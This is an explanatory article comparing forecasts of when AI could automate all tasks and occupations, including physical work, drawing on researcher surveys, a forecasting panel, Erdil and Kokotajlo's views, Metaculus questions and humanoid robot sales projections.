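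The large survey of AI researchers includes physical work. It asked when machines could do every task and, separately, every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the median answers to both questions. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the future of AI with Daniel Kokotajlo in November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives Erdil's median date for "full automation", which presumably includes manual work.

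| Who made the forecast | What AI must be able to do | Physical work? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replace human researchers at an AI company | No | Probably 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Beat leading experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | No | Median 2050 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Presumably | Median 2040 |
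| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | Yes | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | Yes | Median 2116 |

Forecasts that leave out physical work don't reliably give earlier dates. The panel expects AI to master most non-physical tasks ten years after Erdil expects it to automate everything, so these forecasters must disagree about much more than robots. The panel also answered before AI's mathematical successes in the autumn. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters had already raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

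The survey's two median dates are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to deployment, which it says full automation requires. But AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defines full automation as the point when such machines "could be built", whether or not anyone uses them. The wording of the question seems to have changed the answers by decades. The answers also change between surveys, since the median for occupations was 2164 a year earlier.

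AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and reporting a range. Combined this way, the researchers' answers give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects their uncertainty better than either median, but it is so wide that both sides can claim the experts' support.

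Prediction markets now centre on the 2030s for artificial general intelligence, but those dates cover physical work only if the question includes it. Metaculus's question on general AI includes a little, since it requires the system to be able to assemble a model Ferrari. An AI that could operate one well-trained pair of robot arms might meet this requirement but still be unable to mend a pipe.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that before 2030 a company would sell a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 that could learn new tasks from video, up from 45% in October 2025. Several humanoids already cost less than $20,000, and Skild says its software can learn from a single video, so the condition may be easy to meet with a robot that learns only simple tasks.

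A group of 23 forecasters expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic work before 2031. IDC's forecast of just over 510,000 sales a year by 2030 suggests a lower total. Even if companies sold that many in each of the five years from 2026 to 2030, they would sell only about 2.6 million humanoids for all uses.

Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether AI that improves AI software will set off an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo puts the chance of one before 2029 above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. He guesses that production would reach a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. If these forecasts are right, machines could do most physical work before the end of the decade. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at about 20%.

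Erdil nevertheless thinks that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Physical Intelligence's robot took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, so it would have to become about ten times faster in little more than a year.
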